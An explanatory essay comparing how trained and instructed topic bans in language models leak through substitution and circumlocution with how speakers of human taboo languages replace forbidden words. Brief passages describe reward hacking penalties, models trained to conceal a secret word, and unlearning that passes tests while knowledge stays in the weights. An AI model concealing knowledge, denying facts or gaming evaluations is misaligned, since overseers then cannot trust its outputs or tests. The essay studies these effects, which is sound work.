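# How trained topic bans in language models leak through circumlocution, compared with human taboo languages

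## How a topic is banned in a language model, and what can happen to it

A topic ban is any measure meant to stop a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, from producing a certain word or discussing a certain subject. Developers commonly ban bomb-making instructions. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, as Ball and Hackemann report in *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can be used for censorship. In 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wanted its models to mention goblins less often.

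After a word is removed, its subject can still appear under another name or as a description. Leakage means any information about a banned concept that reaches the reader without the word itself.

### How a model chooses its words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores $u_i$ into probabilities:

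$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The slides of Stanford's *Introduction to Large Language Models* illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a developer forbids "all" by setting its score to minus infinity. The formula spreads its probability of 0.44 over the other three words, which rise to 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The model always produces something next, so anyone who bans a word also changes what appears in its place, whether they planned to or not.

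The scores depend on the context, which is all the text the model has received or produced so far, and on the weights, which are the numbers that training sets. An instructed ban is stated in the prompt, so it changes only the context, whereas a trained ban changes the weights through further training.

### Where a ban can act

The easiest place to ban a topic is the system prompt, a hidden text that developers usually put ahead of whatever the user types. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words and included a rule against helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A ban given as an instruction usually puts the forbidden word itself in the context, where it can influence every later token.

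Developers can also directly interfere with the model's choice of tokens. The crude method, used in the worked example, tends to block more than its target because tokens are often pieces of words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic". If the model builds it from "cat" and "atonic", blocking the first piece also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) describe a worse case in *Don't Say It!*. They had models play the party game Taboo in Italian, where a player must describe a word without using a list of forbidden ones. One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*. Their program blocked any token that overlapped with the beginning of a forbidden word, so the short words *per* and *la* led it to block 2,171 tokens.

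A gentler method lets the model write until a forbidden string appears, then returns to where the string began and samples again. Paech and colleagues suppressed 8,000 patterns this way with no loss of writing quality, whereas plain token blocking at that scale lowered the quality score to 28 out of 100. Candussio and colleagues instead looked for patterns of internal activity associated with each forbidden word and steered the model away from them as it wrote. Other filters act on the finished text. *Financial Times* journalists, cited by Ball and Hackemann, saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

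Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, and those examples largely determine what the model produces in place of the banned material. Paech and colleagues wanted to remove "Elara", a name that Google's gemma-3-12b used about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. One of their training examples stops after the word "Princess", marks "Elara" as the wrong continuation and offers Madelyne, Nadia, Freya and Isolde as right ones. Training on such examples cut the banned material across their whole list of patterns by 83 to 92 per cent. Training on refusals teaches a model to decline instead. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to hint at a secret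 word in a guessing game without ever producing it.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many texts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The model is given no example answer to copy, and a ban is a penalty on the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes runs that added penalties during training, including one for "pre-emptive insight attribution" at step 5 of training on clinical counselling and one for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" at step 10 of training on creative writing. Some penalties were added more than once in the same run. A penalty of this kind does not specify what to write instead, so training favours whatever else the scoring system rates highly.

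Unlearning is further training that is supposed to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, defends a strict definition. Given the full training data $D$ and a precisely specified part $F$ that the model should forget, unlearning succeeds if the result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Much of what is called unlearning only lowers the probability of certain answers, scrambles the model's internal response to certain questions, overwrites one fact with another, or trains the model to say "I don't know". *SoK* (2025), a survey, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to keep it out of the model's outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks outcomes from outputs that no longer show the knowledge, through a weaker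 internal trace, to true forgetting. A model at the lowest level can pass ordinary tests while the knowledge remains in its weights.

The earliest way to ban a topic is to remove it from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that does this for knowledge related to biological threats. A blocklist flags suspicious documents, and a small classifier then decides which of them to drop. The classifier used under one per cent of the computation that training took. According to *DETER* (2026), such filtering removes the training signal altogether, and newer variants remove single tokens instead of whole documents. A model that never learned about a topic has no knowledge of it to leak through circumlocution, although Ball and Hackemann point out that later training or the prompt can bring the information back. The method looks unworkable for everyday concepts. Knives,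 for example, appear in cookery, crime fiction, surgery and hardware catalogues, and a developer would have to remove text from all of them.

Developers combine these measures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because a reward for a "Nerdy" personality had favoured texts with creature words. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words out of training data. Its next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction for the coding tool Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant.

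That list also raises the question of what a ban covers, which may be a string of letters, a name, a sentence pattern, or a concept in any wording. OpenAI's investigators found that mentions of raccoons and pigeons had become a tic but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter on animal names would also have caught legitimate uses. The scope of a ban is even less clear when it covers a fact. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still write that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

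### What can become of the banned topic

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The outputs below are invented.

| Outcome | Invented output |
|---|---|
| The word slips out | Copper pans hang over the stove, and a bread knife lies beside the loaf. |
| Substitution | Copper pans hang over the stove, and a blade lies beside the loaf. |
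| Circumlocution | Copper pans hang over the stove, and beside the loaf lies the long toothed tool for slicing it. |
| Refusal | I can't describe what is on this counter. |
| Denial | Copper pans hang over the stove. Nobody keeps anything sharp in a kitchen. |
| Full avoidance | Copper pans hang over the stove, and the kettle has steamed up the window. |

Substitution means using one fixed word or phrase in place of the banned one, so it can only be identified across several texts. If "blade" appears in one kitchen scene after another, readers learn that it means knife. A circumlocution describes the thing without naming it, and the description may change from text to text. If the developer then bans "blade" too and the model switches to "cutter", the pattern begins to resemble the euphemism treadmill, in which each polite replacement takes on the bad associations of the old word and is replaced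 in turn. Refusal and denial both stop the conversation about knives, but readers can tell from a refusal that some rule exists, whereas a denial gives them a false statement instead.

Full avoidance is harder than the last row makes it look. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that a model may never produce "knife" and still drift towards cutting boards and chopping. A model can also overcorrect, describing a kitchen where the cook tears the bread by hand and every vegetable comes from a packet already sliced, until the reader begins to wonder why there are no knives. Strictly, full avoidance means that nobody could tell the text from what the same model writes without a ban.

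### Telling the outcomes apart

Searching a thousand texts about kitchens for "knife" and "knives" detects only the slip, and every other row of the table scores zero. A rate of zero also means little if the word was unlikely to appear anyway. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, prompts that neither mentioned nor banned a concept led to its mention only 10 per cent of the time. Instructed bans reduced the rate to zero, but the text was still slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than text from the neutral prompts.

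Unlearning research has a similar problem. In many of its tests, a model counts as having forgotten the data when its answer no longer resembles the reference answer. A model that refuses everything scores very well on such a test, as Yoon and colleagues observe, whereas a model that had never seen the data might still give a partly correct answer.

Recoverability is a better measure because it tests what a reader can work out. It is the rate at which a person or a second model can identify the banned concept from the text alone. (Ramnauth and Scassellati use "recoverable" differently, for information that a statistical probe can find inside the model, whether or not it shows in the text.) The simplest way to measure it is free guessing. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, told it not to reveal the word, and had it write a story. A guesser model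 then had up to 20 tries to name the word. A correct guess is strong evidence of a leak because the guesser could have named any word, but failure is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since a story may lean noticeably towards music without anyone guessing "violin".

To detect fainter traces, Holtzman and West used a forced-choice test. The guesser sees two stories that the writer model produced with different secret words, is given one of the words, and picks the story that goes with it. Chance is 50 per cent. In the kitchen example, one description would come from a model banned from mentioning knives and the other from the same model banned from mentioning kettles. When each pair was shown in only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76 per cent of the time. Holtzman and West therefore ran each pair in both orders, so that a guesser relying only on position would score exactly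 50 per cent. Their 15 words make 105 pairs, and testing each pair in two orders with two target words gives 420 trials per model. A score well below 50 per cent is also informative, because a guesser that is reliably wrong has detected a real difference between the texts, quite possibly that the writer steered away from its word. Scores both above and below chance occurred, although the secret word appeared in none of the stories.

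The main weakness of recoverability as a measure is that it depends on the reader as much as on the text. When human players in the study by Candussio and colleagues gave spontaneous descriptions for Taboo, other people named the target 95 per cent of the time. A small Google model, gemma-3-4b, had the target among its ten most likely guesses in about 10 per cent of cases. A low score from a weak guesser is therefore weak evidence that a ban has worked.

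### Why look at human taboos

People have long lived under word bans, and linguists have recorded how speakers responded. In parts of the world, nobody may say the name of someone who has died. In Nguni-speaking communities of southern Africa, married women had to avoid even the sounds in a father-in-law's name. Some communities keep an avoidance register, a special vocabulary used near certain people or in certain situations. These records cover ordinary talk over generations, which no experiment on a language model does, and they often make clear what the ban covered.

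The comparison with human taboo languages is weaker when a model has no need to mention the banned topic. People who may not use a word generally still need to talk about the thing and be understood. A model banned from mentioning knives can easily leave them out of a description of a kitchen, but it can hardly explain how to fillet a fish without them. If models behave like human speakers, substitution and circumlocution should be most common in tasks that need the banned concept.

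Once a ban of known kind and scope has brought the banned word down to zero, two questions can be tested. The first is how often a capable reader can still recover the concept, compared with text the same model writes under no ban. The second is whether, when the reader succeeds, the text contains one recurring replacement, a fresh description each time, or a conspicuous gap. If readers recover the concept no more often than they do from the unbanned text, and there is no sign of refusal or denial, that would point to full avoidance. A recurring replacement would point to substitution, and a treadmill would also require that the replacement become objectionable and give way to another. The answers may well differ between instructed and trained bans, and most of the experiments so far concern instructed ones.

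## How speakers of taboo languages replace forbidden words

Until about 1930, speakers of Dyirbal, an Aboriginal language of north-east Queensland, had two words for almost everything. Water was *bana* in Guwal, the everyday style, and *jujama* in Jalnguy, the style they used near certain relatives. Fire was *buni* or *yibay*, and a woman was *jugumbil* or *jayanmi*. The linguist R. M. W. Dixon first heard these pairs in the 1960s from Chloe, a speaker who taught him Jalnguy although some of the old people had warned her not to. Languagehat's blog series *Dixon* reprints the parts of his memoir that describe this work.

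Jalnguy is an avoidance register, a type of language that linguists often call a mother-in-law language. Its speakers had to avoid nearly the whole everyday vocabulary, which is far more than developers usually try to ban in a model, but they could still talk about their daily lives.

### Who had to switch, and when

A man had to use Jalnguy with his mother-in-law, and she used it with him. The rule also applied between a woman and her father-in-law and between certain cousins. "Mother-in-law" could include women other than the wife's own mother. *Edible Gender, Mother-in-Law Style, and Other Grammatical Wonders* (Robertson, 2021), a review of Dixon's book of the same name, reports more precisely that the register's purpose was to mark avoidance between cross-cousins, the children of a brother and a sister. Relatives in these categories did not normally look each other in the eye or stay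 alone together.

If a man was talking to his wife in Guwal and her mother came within earshot, he had to switch at once. Chloe told Dixon that nobody had any choice. The mother's presence required the switch, whatever the couple were discussing. Kruspe and Burenhult, in *Pronouns in affinal avoidance registers*, call such systems "interactionally based" and contrast them with "referentially based" taboos, which forbid speakers to say an in-law's name and often words that sound like it.

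Children probably learned Jalnguy some years after Guwal, from cross-cousins who used it around them, and by puberty they spoke it fluently. The rule resembled a trained ban because speakers absorbed it over years and nobody had to restate it before each conversation. But it applied only in certain company, and speakers kept the everyday word to use everywhere else.

### What changes in a sentence

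Jalnguy had the same sounds as Guwal and almost exactly the same grammar. Dixon (1972) writes in *The Dyirbal Language of North Queensland* that a tribe's two styles shared no vocabulary, although later work lists four words for grandparents as exceptions. Robertson notes that speakers also kept personal names.

Farther north, men who spoke Guugu Yimidhirr had a similar register. John Haviland's *Guugu Yimithirr Brother-in-law Language*, first published in 1979, names it after the wife's brother because a man typically used it with him. In the New Guinea Highlands, Kalam people switch vocabulary when they gather the nuts of a mountain pandanus tree. Atlas Obscura's *This Language Is Only Used When Collecting Nuts in New Guinea* gives a sentence in both vocabularies.

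| Language | Everyday version | Avoidance version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guugu Yimidhirr | *Ngayu mayi buda-nhu* | *Ngayu gudhubay bambanga-nhu* | I want to eat food |
| Kalam | *Mnm tmey ma-g-n-mn* | *Laj mayab ma-tgom-n-mn* | You mustn't use bad language |

In the Guugu Yimidhirr sentence, the word for "I" and the purpose ending *-nhu* stay the same, while the words for "food" and "eat" change. In the Kalam sentence, only the pieces attached to the verb root stay the same.

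The unchanged grammar greatly helps speakers make up for the loss of most of their vocabulary. Guwal, for example, has one verb for breaking something and another for something breaking. Jalnguy has a single root, *yuwa-*, and speakers add the ending *-rri-* to get the second meaning.

Guugu Yimidhirr speakers replaced fewer words. A man could use many everyday words with his brother-in-law as long as he said them slowly and softly. For the fruit *bambubul*, he replaced only the general word for plant food in front of the name, so *mayi bambubul* became *gudhubay bambubul*. Most pronouns also stayed the same, but the plural "you", *yurra*, replaced every other form of "you", much as some European languages use a plural "you" for politeness.

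### One avoidance word for several everyday words

Jalnguy had a much smaller vocabulary than Guwal. In a 1971 passage that Haviland quotes, Dixon estimated that it was something like a quarter the size. Dixon's *The Anatomy of Avoidance* (2025), the first comprehensive study of Jalnguy, gives a newer figure of about one-sixth. Jalnguy was smaller mostly because some of its words each covered a whole group of everyday ones, as in these sets from the memoir extracts on Languagehat.

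| Jalnguy word | Guwal words it replaces |
|---|---|
| *dimaniny* | *marbu* (louse), *nunggan* (larger louse), *daynyjar* (tick), *mindiliny* (larger tick) |
| *jubumban* | *bijin* (hit with a rounded object), *jilwan* (kick, or shove with the knee), *dudan* (mash food with a stone), *dalinyu* (strike something on the ground, for instance by falling on it) |
| *nyirrindan* | four verbs for kinds of spearing, *nyuban* (poke a stick into the ground), *nyirran* (poke something sharp into something), *gidan* (poke a stick into a hollow log) |
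| *gundumman* | *julman* (squeeze), *bugaman* (chase and catch) |

The last group puzzled Dixon until Chloe explained that *gundumman* means "bring together". Hands come together when someone kneads flour, and a pursuer comes together with a runaway steer. Another verb, *banyin*, means to get at grubs by sinking a stone tomahawk into a rotten log, then lifting both by the handle and bashing the log against a tree until it splits. Dixon had recorded the verb as meaning "cut". But Chloe and the other speakers who helped her rendered it with *bubaman*, the Jalnguy word for shaking, waving or bashing something, rather than *jalnggan*, "cut". A broad replacement therefore preserves the part of the meaning that speakers treat as essential, and an outsider may guess that part wrongly.

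Dixon learned how speakers recovered the finer distinctions by asking for translations in both directions. He first asked for the Jalnguy equivalent of each word in the Guwal vocabulary. Then he made a card for each Jalnguy verb, listing all the Guwal verbs it had replaced, and asked how to say the Jalnguy verb in Guwal. Most cards listed four to six verbs, so he expected several answers. According to Languagehat's extract, Chloe gave only *bijin* for *jubumban*, and when he asked for more, she said there were none. When he read out the other three verbs on the card, she agreed that they were *jubumban* too. The same thing happened with the other cards. Dixon then asked a second speaker, George, who gave the same verb as Chloe every time.

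Dixon then asked how speakers would distinguish *bijin* from *jilwan* in Jalnguy when the difference mattered. They still used *jubumban* alone for *bijin*, but for *jilwan* they said *winarra-gu jubumban*, "hit with the foot", or *wangabay-ju jubumban*, "hit with the knee". In other cases too, the central verb needed no addition, and each of the others could take one. So a bare Jalnguy verb seems to have had a default meaning, and speakers added words only when they meant something else.

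Dixon used this to distinguish nuclear verbs, which have broad meanings and occur often, from non-nuclear verbs, which speakers can define by adding something to a nuclear verb. In English, for example, "stare" can be defined as "look hard". Jalnguy had only nuclear verbs. Dixon suspected that verbs in every language divide this way. The matching answers from Chloe and George are good evidence about Dyirbal, especially since he had not expected them, but they are weak evidence for a claim about all languages.

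Haviland found the same technique in Guugu Yimidhirr. The avoidance verb *balil* replaces everyday verbs for going, walking, crawling, paddling, drifting and limping. Speakers add words to make the meaning specific, as in *balil wabirrbi*, "go on water", for floating and *dyirrun balil*, "go badly", for limping. The avoidance vocabulary also has general words that everyday speech lacks. For example, *daarraalngan* covers all kangaroos and wallabies, while everyday Guugu Yimidhirr has names for at least ten kinds but no general term.

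Some groupings are harder to explain. The word *dyinu* covers the hip, chin, knee, elbow, heel, armpit and other bony or jointed parts of the body, as well as the wild pheasant, the water rat, the worm, a short red lizard and the native cat. If a man said that his *dyinu* hurt, listeners could presumably tell that he meant a body part, but he might well have had to point to show which one.

### How much information a broad word loses

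The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a listener hears *jubumban* and the four Guwal verbs behind it are equally common. To find out which one the speaker would have used in everyday talk, the listener needs two yes-or-no questions: the first cuts four candidates to two, and the second cuts two to one. Information theory measures this in bits, one bit being the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely:

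$$\log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

Adding "with the foot" leaves only *jilwan*, so a single modifier restores both bits. The modifier adds one word, which a speaker can leave out whenever the difference does not matter.

Real words are not equally common. If the everyday words in a group have probabilities $p_i$, the average loss is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If *bijin* accounted for 70 per cent of uses and the other three verbs for 10 per cent each, the loss would drop to about 1.36 bits, below the maximum of 2 bits for a group of four, because a listener who always assumed *bijin* would usually be right. Context lowers the loss further. If the conversation is already about preparing food with a stone, the listener will probably think of *dudan* before the speaker adds anything.

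If each Jalnguy word stood for six equally common Guwal words, as a vocabulary one-sixth the size would suggest, the same formula would give a rough average loss of $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits per word, across the whole register. For the 18 body parts and animals that Haviland lists under *dyinu*, the loss would be 4.2 bits if all 18 were equally common.

Leakage depends more on how much information the replacement word keeps. A hypothetical language has 64 equally common everyday verbs and 16 avoidance verbs, each of which replaces four of the everyday ones. An everyday verb carries $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits and an avoidance verb carries $\log_2 16 = 4$. The avoidance verb alone therefore gives the listener two-thirds of the information that would be lost if the speaker left the verb out.

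A ban that pushes a language model towards broader words would have a similar effect. Replacing "knife" with "blade" loses the difference between a knife and a sword, but readers don't need that distinction in a description of a kitchen counter. Holtzman and West's free-guessing test allows up to 20 tries, so a word that left four candidates would hardly hinder the guesser.

### Where the replacements come from

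According to Robertson, Dixon traces Jalnguy words to three processes. Most often, speakers borrowed an everyday word from a nearby language or dialect. Sometimes they borrowed a neighbour's avoidance word instead, and in several cases they distorted the sounds of an everyday word of their own. The records are too uneven to show who borrowed from whom, or when, but the everyday word for the sun in Yidiny, a neighbouring language, is also the avoidance word for it in Ngadjan, a dialect of Dyirbal.

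Haviland noticed something similar while learning the avoidance words of Guugu Yimidhirr. His teacher spoke the Inland dialect, and when asked for the respectful version of an Inland word, he often offered the Coastal one. Rare and unfamiliar words were also more likely to be acceptable unchanged. Haviland concludes that speakers replaced many words, including inoffensive ones about food and eating, simply because they were familiar.

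Guugu Yimidhirr speakers could always talk about axes, but the acceptable word depended on the listener. The everyday word *warrbi* also means the male genitals, so a man should not say it to his sister. He could say *guliirra* to her, or in modern times the English word "axe", without offending her. With his brother-in-law or father-in-law he needed a third Guugu Yimidhirr word, *gadiil-baga*, which speakers considered the most polite.

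Other replacements began as circumlocutions. In Jalnguy, the kookaburra, a bird whose call sounds like human laughter, is "he who laughs a lot". Once everyone uses such a phrase for the kookaburra every time, it works as a substitution. Jalnguy speakers also sometimes used gesture or tone of voice to distinguish a word's meanings, which a model that produces only text cannot do.

### When the forbidden words differ from family to family

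Married women in Nguni-speaking communities, which include Zulu, Xhosa and Swazi speakers, traditionally follow a custom called hlonipha. A woman avoids the names of her father-in-law and other senior men of his family, and words built on the same roots as those names. She either changes the sounds of the forbidden word or uses a different word, such as a synonym. In an invented English example, a woman whose father-in-law was called Stone might call a stone a "tone" or a "rock".

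A woman's forbidden words depend on the names in her husband's family, so two neighbours can have different lists, and no single set of replacements would suit every woman. Listeners presumably sometimes have to work out a replacement that they don't use themselves. This is fairly easy whether the speaker alters the word, which leaves it resembling the original, or uses a synonym, which is already in the language.

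Women who speak Kambaata and Sidamo in south-western Ethiopia have a related custom but use a wider range of replacements: paraphrases, loanwords, words with similar meanings and even antonyms. A stranger would presumably take an antonym literally, but a listener who knows the custom can understand that the speaker means the opposite. On Santa Cruz in the Solomon Islands, a taboo on the names of in-laws also covers the common words that make up those names. Speakers borrow a replacement from a neighbouring dialect, invent a circumlocution or modify the word.

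These practices are closer to a typical ban on a language model than Jalnguy is. Jalnguy speakers inherited an equivalent for every word, but developers who ban words rarely supply a replacement for each one, so the model has to improvise with the vocabulary it already has. The human evidence suggests that improvising is only a minor handicap as long as the listener can follow it.

### Vocabularies that outsiders are not meant to know

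Several peoples of the New Guinea Highlands camp in the forest each year to harvest and cook the nuts of the karuka, a kind of pandanus tree. Many ordinary words are thought to harm the plants because of their associations, so people of all ages are expected to know the replacements before they enter the area. These pandanus languages contain up to about a thousand substitute words and phrases, mostly for things that come up on such a trip. They use the grammar of the speakers' mother tongue. As in Jalnguy, broad terms replace groups of narrower ones, especially for plants and animals, and some words are loans.

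The beliefs behind the custom vary. Kewa speakers use their pandanus language as protection against mountain spirits and generally avoid it outside the area where the trees grow, because they fear the spirits will hear it and come down to investigate. Kalam speakers use theirs to keep the nuts from turning out watery, tough or rotten, and may speak it elsewhere without penalty. They also switch to it when they cook or eat cassowary, a large flightless bird that is a cousin of humans in Kalam myth. The linguist Andrew Pawley, whom Atlas Obscura interviewed, regards the practice as a form of magic for influencing how things turn out.

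People can still talk about the nuts under these rules. Kalam speakers keep the ordinary word for the pandanus itself, *alŋaw*, even in the pandanus language, while Kewa speakers replace *aga* with *rumala agaa*. Outsiders who do not know the special words may be allowed to speak Tok Pisin, a lingua franca of Papua New Guinea, which lets them name everything the special vocabulary covers without breaking the rule. The ban must therefore apply to the local everyday words, since a ban on the subjects would exclude Tok Pisin as well.

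Speakers also have to keep replacing words in the vocabulary as people outside the area learn them. This differs from replacing a polite word because it has picked up bad associations. Everyone in the camp understands a new replacement, but a stranger may not. If a model and its regular users settled on a private term for a banned topic, an outside guesser could fail to identify the topic in text that those users easily understand.

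### When speakers fall silent

Speakers who share a replacement vocabulary seem able to discuss a subject fully. The best direct evidence is a conversation that Dixon recorded between Chloe and a friend, Rosie Runaway. They talked in Jalnguy about walking in the bush, getting hot, bathing in a creek and plaiting a bag from lawyer vine, then lamented that they were the last who could speak it. According to Languagehat's extract, neither ever lapsed into Guwal. Dixon maintained that speakers could say in Jalnguy everything they could say in Guwal. However, the women were not in an avoidance relationship and were reviving a style unused for some thirty years, so the conversation is better evidence of what Jalnguy could express than of what people said to their in-laws.

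Some taboos forbid speech altogether. A Guugu Yimidhirr man was not allowed to address his mother-in-law in any vocabulary. If he could not avoid being near her, he sat with his head bowed and said nothing. Haviland heard that in earlier times a man who used everyday words to her would have been speared.

Even then, people could communicate indirectly. A man's wife and children could talk to her mother. Haviland's teacher, Billy Muundu, imagined a father-in-law who wants to know whether his son-in-law has a four-pronged spear. He asks his daughter where her husband's *yalnggan* is, using the avoidance word for spears, and she tells him. The prohibition kept the two men from speaking to each other, but it didn't forbid talking about spears. Among the Umpila, farther north on Cape York Peninsula, a man could speak to his child or even his dog when he wanted to tell his father-in-law something.

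Guugu Yimidhirr avoidance speech has no equivalents for the everyday words for penis, vagina, testicles, pubic hair, masturbation or sexual intercourse. Vulgarity cannot fully explain their absence, because the words for "buttock", "excrement" and "urine" are also impolite but do have equivalents. Haviland argues that the missing words were reminders of the sexual relationship on which a man's tie to his wife's family rested. Muundu gave a similar explanation for the shame a man felt before his mother-in-law, saying that he had married her child and her daughter had his children.

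Speakers could also have talked around sex by borrowing a Coastal word or putting together a description, as they did for other things. Men traded obscene jokes with their grandfathers that were often roundabout, such as telling someone to "be wide", meaning to spread his legs. They did not use such circumlocutions with their in-laws. This is probably the closest the Australian material comes to full avoidance, and it occurs where people objected to the subject itself.

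The Dyirbal restriction on topics did not depend on the special vocabulary, Jalnguy. After 1930, people stopped using Jalnguy and spoke Guwal in front of everyone, which ended the ban on words. But a son-in-law still did not look his mother-in-law in the eye, and he still spoke softly and avoided risqué subjects when she was there.

Neither linguist could measure how often people chose silence over a replacement, so even a register with a word for everything may have gone largely unused. Dixon was working with people's memories. Haviland learned almost everything he knew about the register's structure from Muundu, and he warns that most of his material is idealised accounts of how people ought to behave. He did hear several older men use the style among themselves at a reunion in 1977. He knew much less about how a mother-in-law behaved than about how her son-in-law did. In 1935 the anthropologist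 Donald Thomson called the Umpila register a skeleton language and thought its small size might reflect how little the people who used it said to one another.

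## What a human taboo covers: names, sounds, words and things

Taboos differ greatly in how much they cover. The narrowest apply to a written or spoken form, such as the characters of an emperor's name. Others extend to ordinary words that sound like a name, and a few discourage people from mentioning a thing at all. A Guugu Yimidhirr man, for example, could talk about axes with anyone he was allowed to address if he chose the right word, but he had no acceptable word for sex in front of his in-laws.

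### The characters of an emperor's name

In imperial China, people were not supposed to write or say the given name of the emperor or of his ancestors. A Chinese given name usually has one or two characters, which are often also ordinary words, so the ban affected texts that had nothing to do with the emperor. The Forbidden City in Beijing had a gate named Xuanwu, "Black Warrior". The Kangxi Emperor's given name, Xuanye, begins with the same character, so the gate became Shenwu, "Divine Might".

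A writer could avoid a forbidden character by replacing it, usually with a synonym or a character that sounded similar, by leaving a blank, or by omitting one of its strokes, normally the last. A reader who saw a familiar character without its last stroke lost almost nothing, but had to rely on context to fill in a blank. A synonym read smoothly and could hide the avoidance. Even so, historians use such replacements to date old texts, because writers generally had no reason to avoid a character until an emperor with that name came to the throne.

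Some emperors set the scope of the ban themselves. Taizong of the Tang dynasty had the given name Shimin, made up of two very common characters. He ordered people to avoid *shi* and *min* only when one directly followed the other. His son Gaozong later banned each character on its own, so the chancellor Li Shiji had to become Li Ji. This is like extending a ban on "sunflower" to "sun" and "flower". An earlier emperor, Xuan of Han, had made his name easier to avoid by changing it from Bingyi to a much rarer character. Developers who block tokens end up with a ban like Gaozong's, as when blocking *per la miseria* also removed *per* and *la*.

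The Chinese taboo affected speech too. The first month of the year was called *zhèngyuè*, which sounded like Zheng, the given name of the First Emperor of Qin. People first changed the tone, to *zhēngyuè*, and later renamed the month. In northern Vietnam, rice paper was called *bánh tráng* until the word clashed with the name of a ruling lord, Trịnh Tráng. People renamed it *bánh đa* and could still buy it and talk about it.

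### Words that sound like a name

Taboos on names also affect everyday vocabulary in much of the Pacific. Gary Simons, in *Word Taboo and Comparative Austronesian Linguistics* (1982), surveyed 75 languages of the Austronesian family, which stretches from Madagascar to Polynesia. He found a taboo on some kind of personal name in 65 of them. For 50 of these, his sources recorded how far the taboo extended.

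| What speakers avoid | Languages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name | 16 | 32% |
| The name and the ordinary word it contains | 25 | 50% |
| Also words that merely resemble the name | 9 | 18% |

Santa Cruz in the Solomon Islands provides an example of the middle row. Women's names there begin with *i-*, and *kio* means "bird", so a woman may be named Ikio. Her son-in-law may not say her name, and he also has to find another way to talk about birds.

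Tahiti belongs in the last row. When a king called Tu came to the throne, *tu*, "stand", became *tia*. Longer words that contained his name changed too, even though their meanings had nothing to do with him. *Fetu*, "star", became *fetia*, and *tui*, "strike", became *tiai*. The replacements kept part of the original word, so a listener who had heard about the new king could probably guess what *fetia* meant.

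Similar rules existed in Africa. The Dwandwe of southern Africa had a chief called Langa, which means "sun", so they rearranged the sounds of the ordinary word to get *gala*. People were still using *gala* more than a century after he died. *Names of Relations tabooed*, a section of James Frazer's *The Golden Bough*, describes bans between in-laws on any word that shared even one syllable with the relative's name. Kambaata and Sidamo wives in Ethiopia have a slightly narrower custom, which covers words that begin with the same syllable as the name of the husband's mother or father. Hlonipha, the Nguni wives' custom, covers words built on the same roots as the men's names.

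In many Aboriginal communities in Australia, the name of someone who has died is taboo during mourning, which may last a couple of months for a baby and up to four years for a prominent leader. In central Australia the ban extends to any word that sounds similar (Simpson and Nash 1981, *No-name in central Australia*). Warlpiri speakers and some of their neighbours use *kumunjayi* in place of the forbidden name.

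*Kumunjayi* can replace any name that has become taboo, whereas a Jalnguy word replaced only a small group of everyday words. A listener who hears *kumunjayi* therefore knows that a name is banned but has to work out which one from context. In a family that has just lost one person, context is probably enough. Other speakers use a description such as "that old lady", or a kinship term. Where the taboo also applies to living people and places with the same name, they too need another name for a while.

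The Kwaio of Malaita, another of the Solomon Islands, avoid the names of dead ancestors. In 1969, the anthropologist Roger Keesing and his Kwaio co-author Jonathan Fifi'i explained that a name is associated with the essence of the person. An ancestor's name becomes sacred along with the ancestor's spirit, so using a related word can intrude on that sacredness. According to Simons's summary of their work, the taboo usually covers words inside the name and sometimes words that only sound like it. Descendants may not say these words, and other people may not say them in front of the descendants. In one Kwaio area, 12 per cent of basic vocabulary was entirely off limits to at least some residents, and another 5 per cent was off limits in certain constructions.

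A single list of forbidden words could not capture the Kwaio taboo, because whether a word was safe depended on its connection to a name, the ancestors of everyone within earshot and sometimes the construction in which it appeared. Kwaio speakers could still talk about the subject by stretching the meaning of an existing word, borrowing one, altering the sounds of the old one or describing the thing. Other people could go on using the ordinary word elsewhere.

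### Animals that people avoid naming

In other taboos, the danger lies in the thing itself. The usual example is the word for "bear" in Indo-European, the family that includes most languages of Europe and many of South Asia. The original word survives in Greek *árktos*, Latin *ursus*, Sanskrit *ṛkṣa* and Welsh *arth*, but the Slavic and Germanic languages lost it. Russian has *medved'*, originally "honey-eater", and English has "bear", which linguists traditionally explain as "the brown one". On this account, people in the northern forests feared that saying the animal's real name would summon it, so they described it instead.

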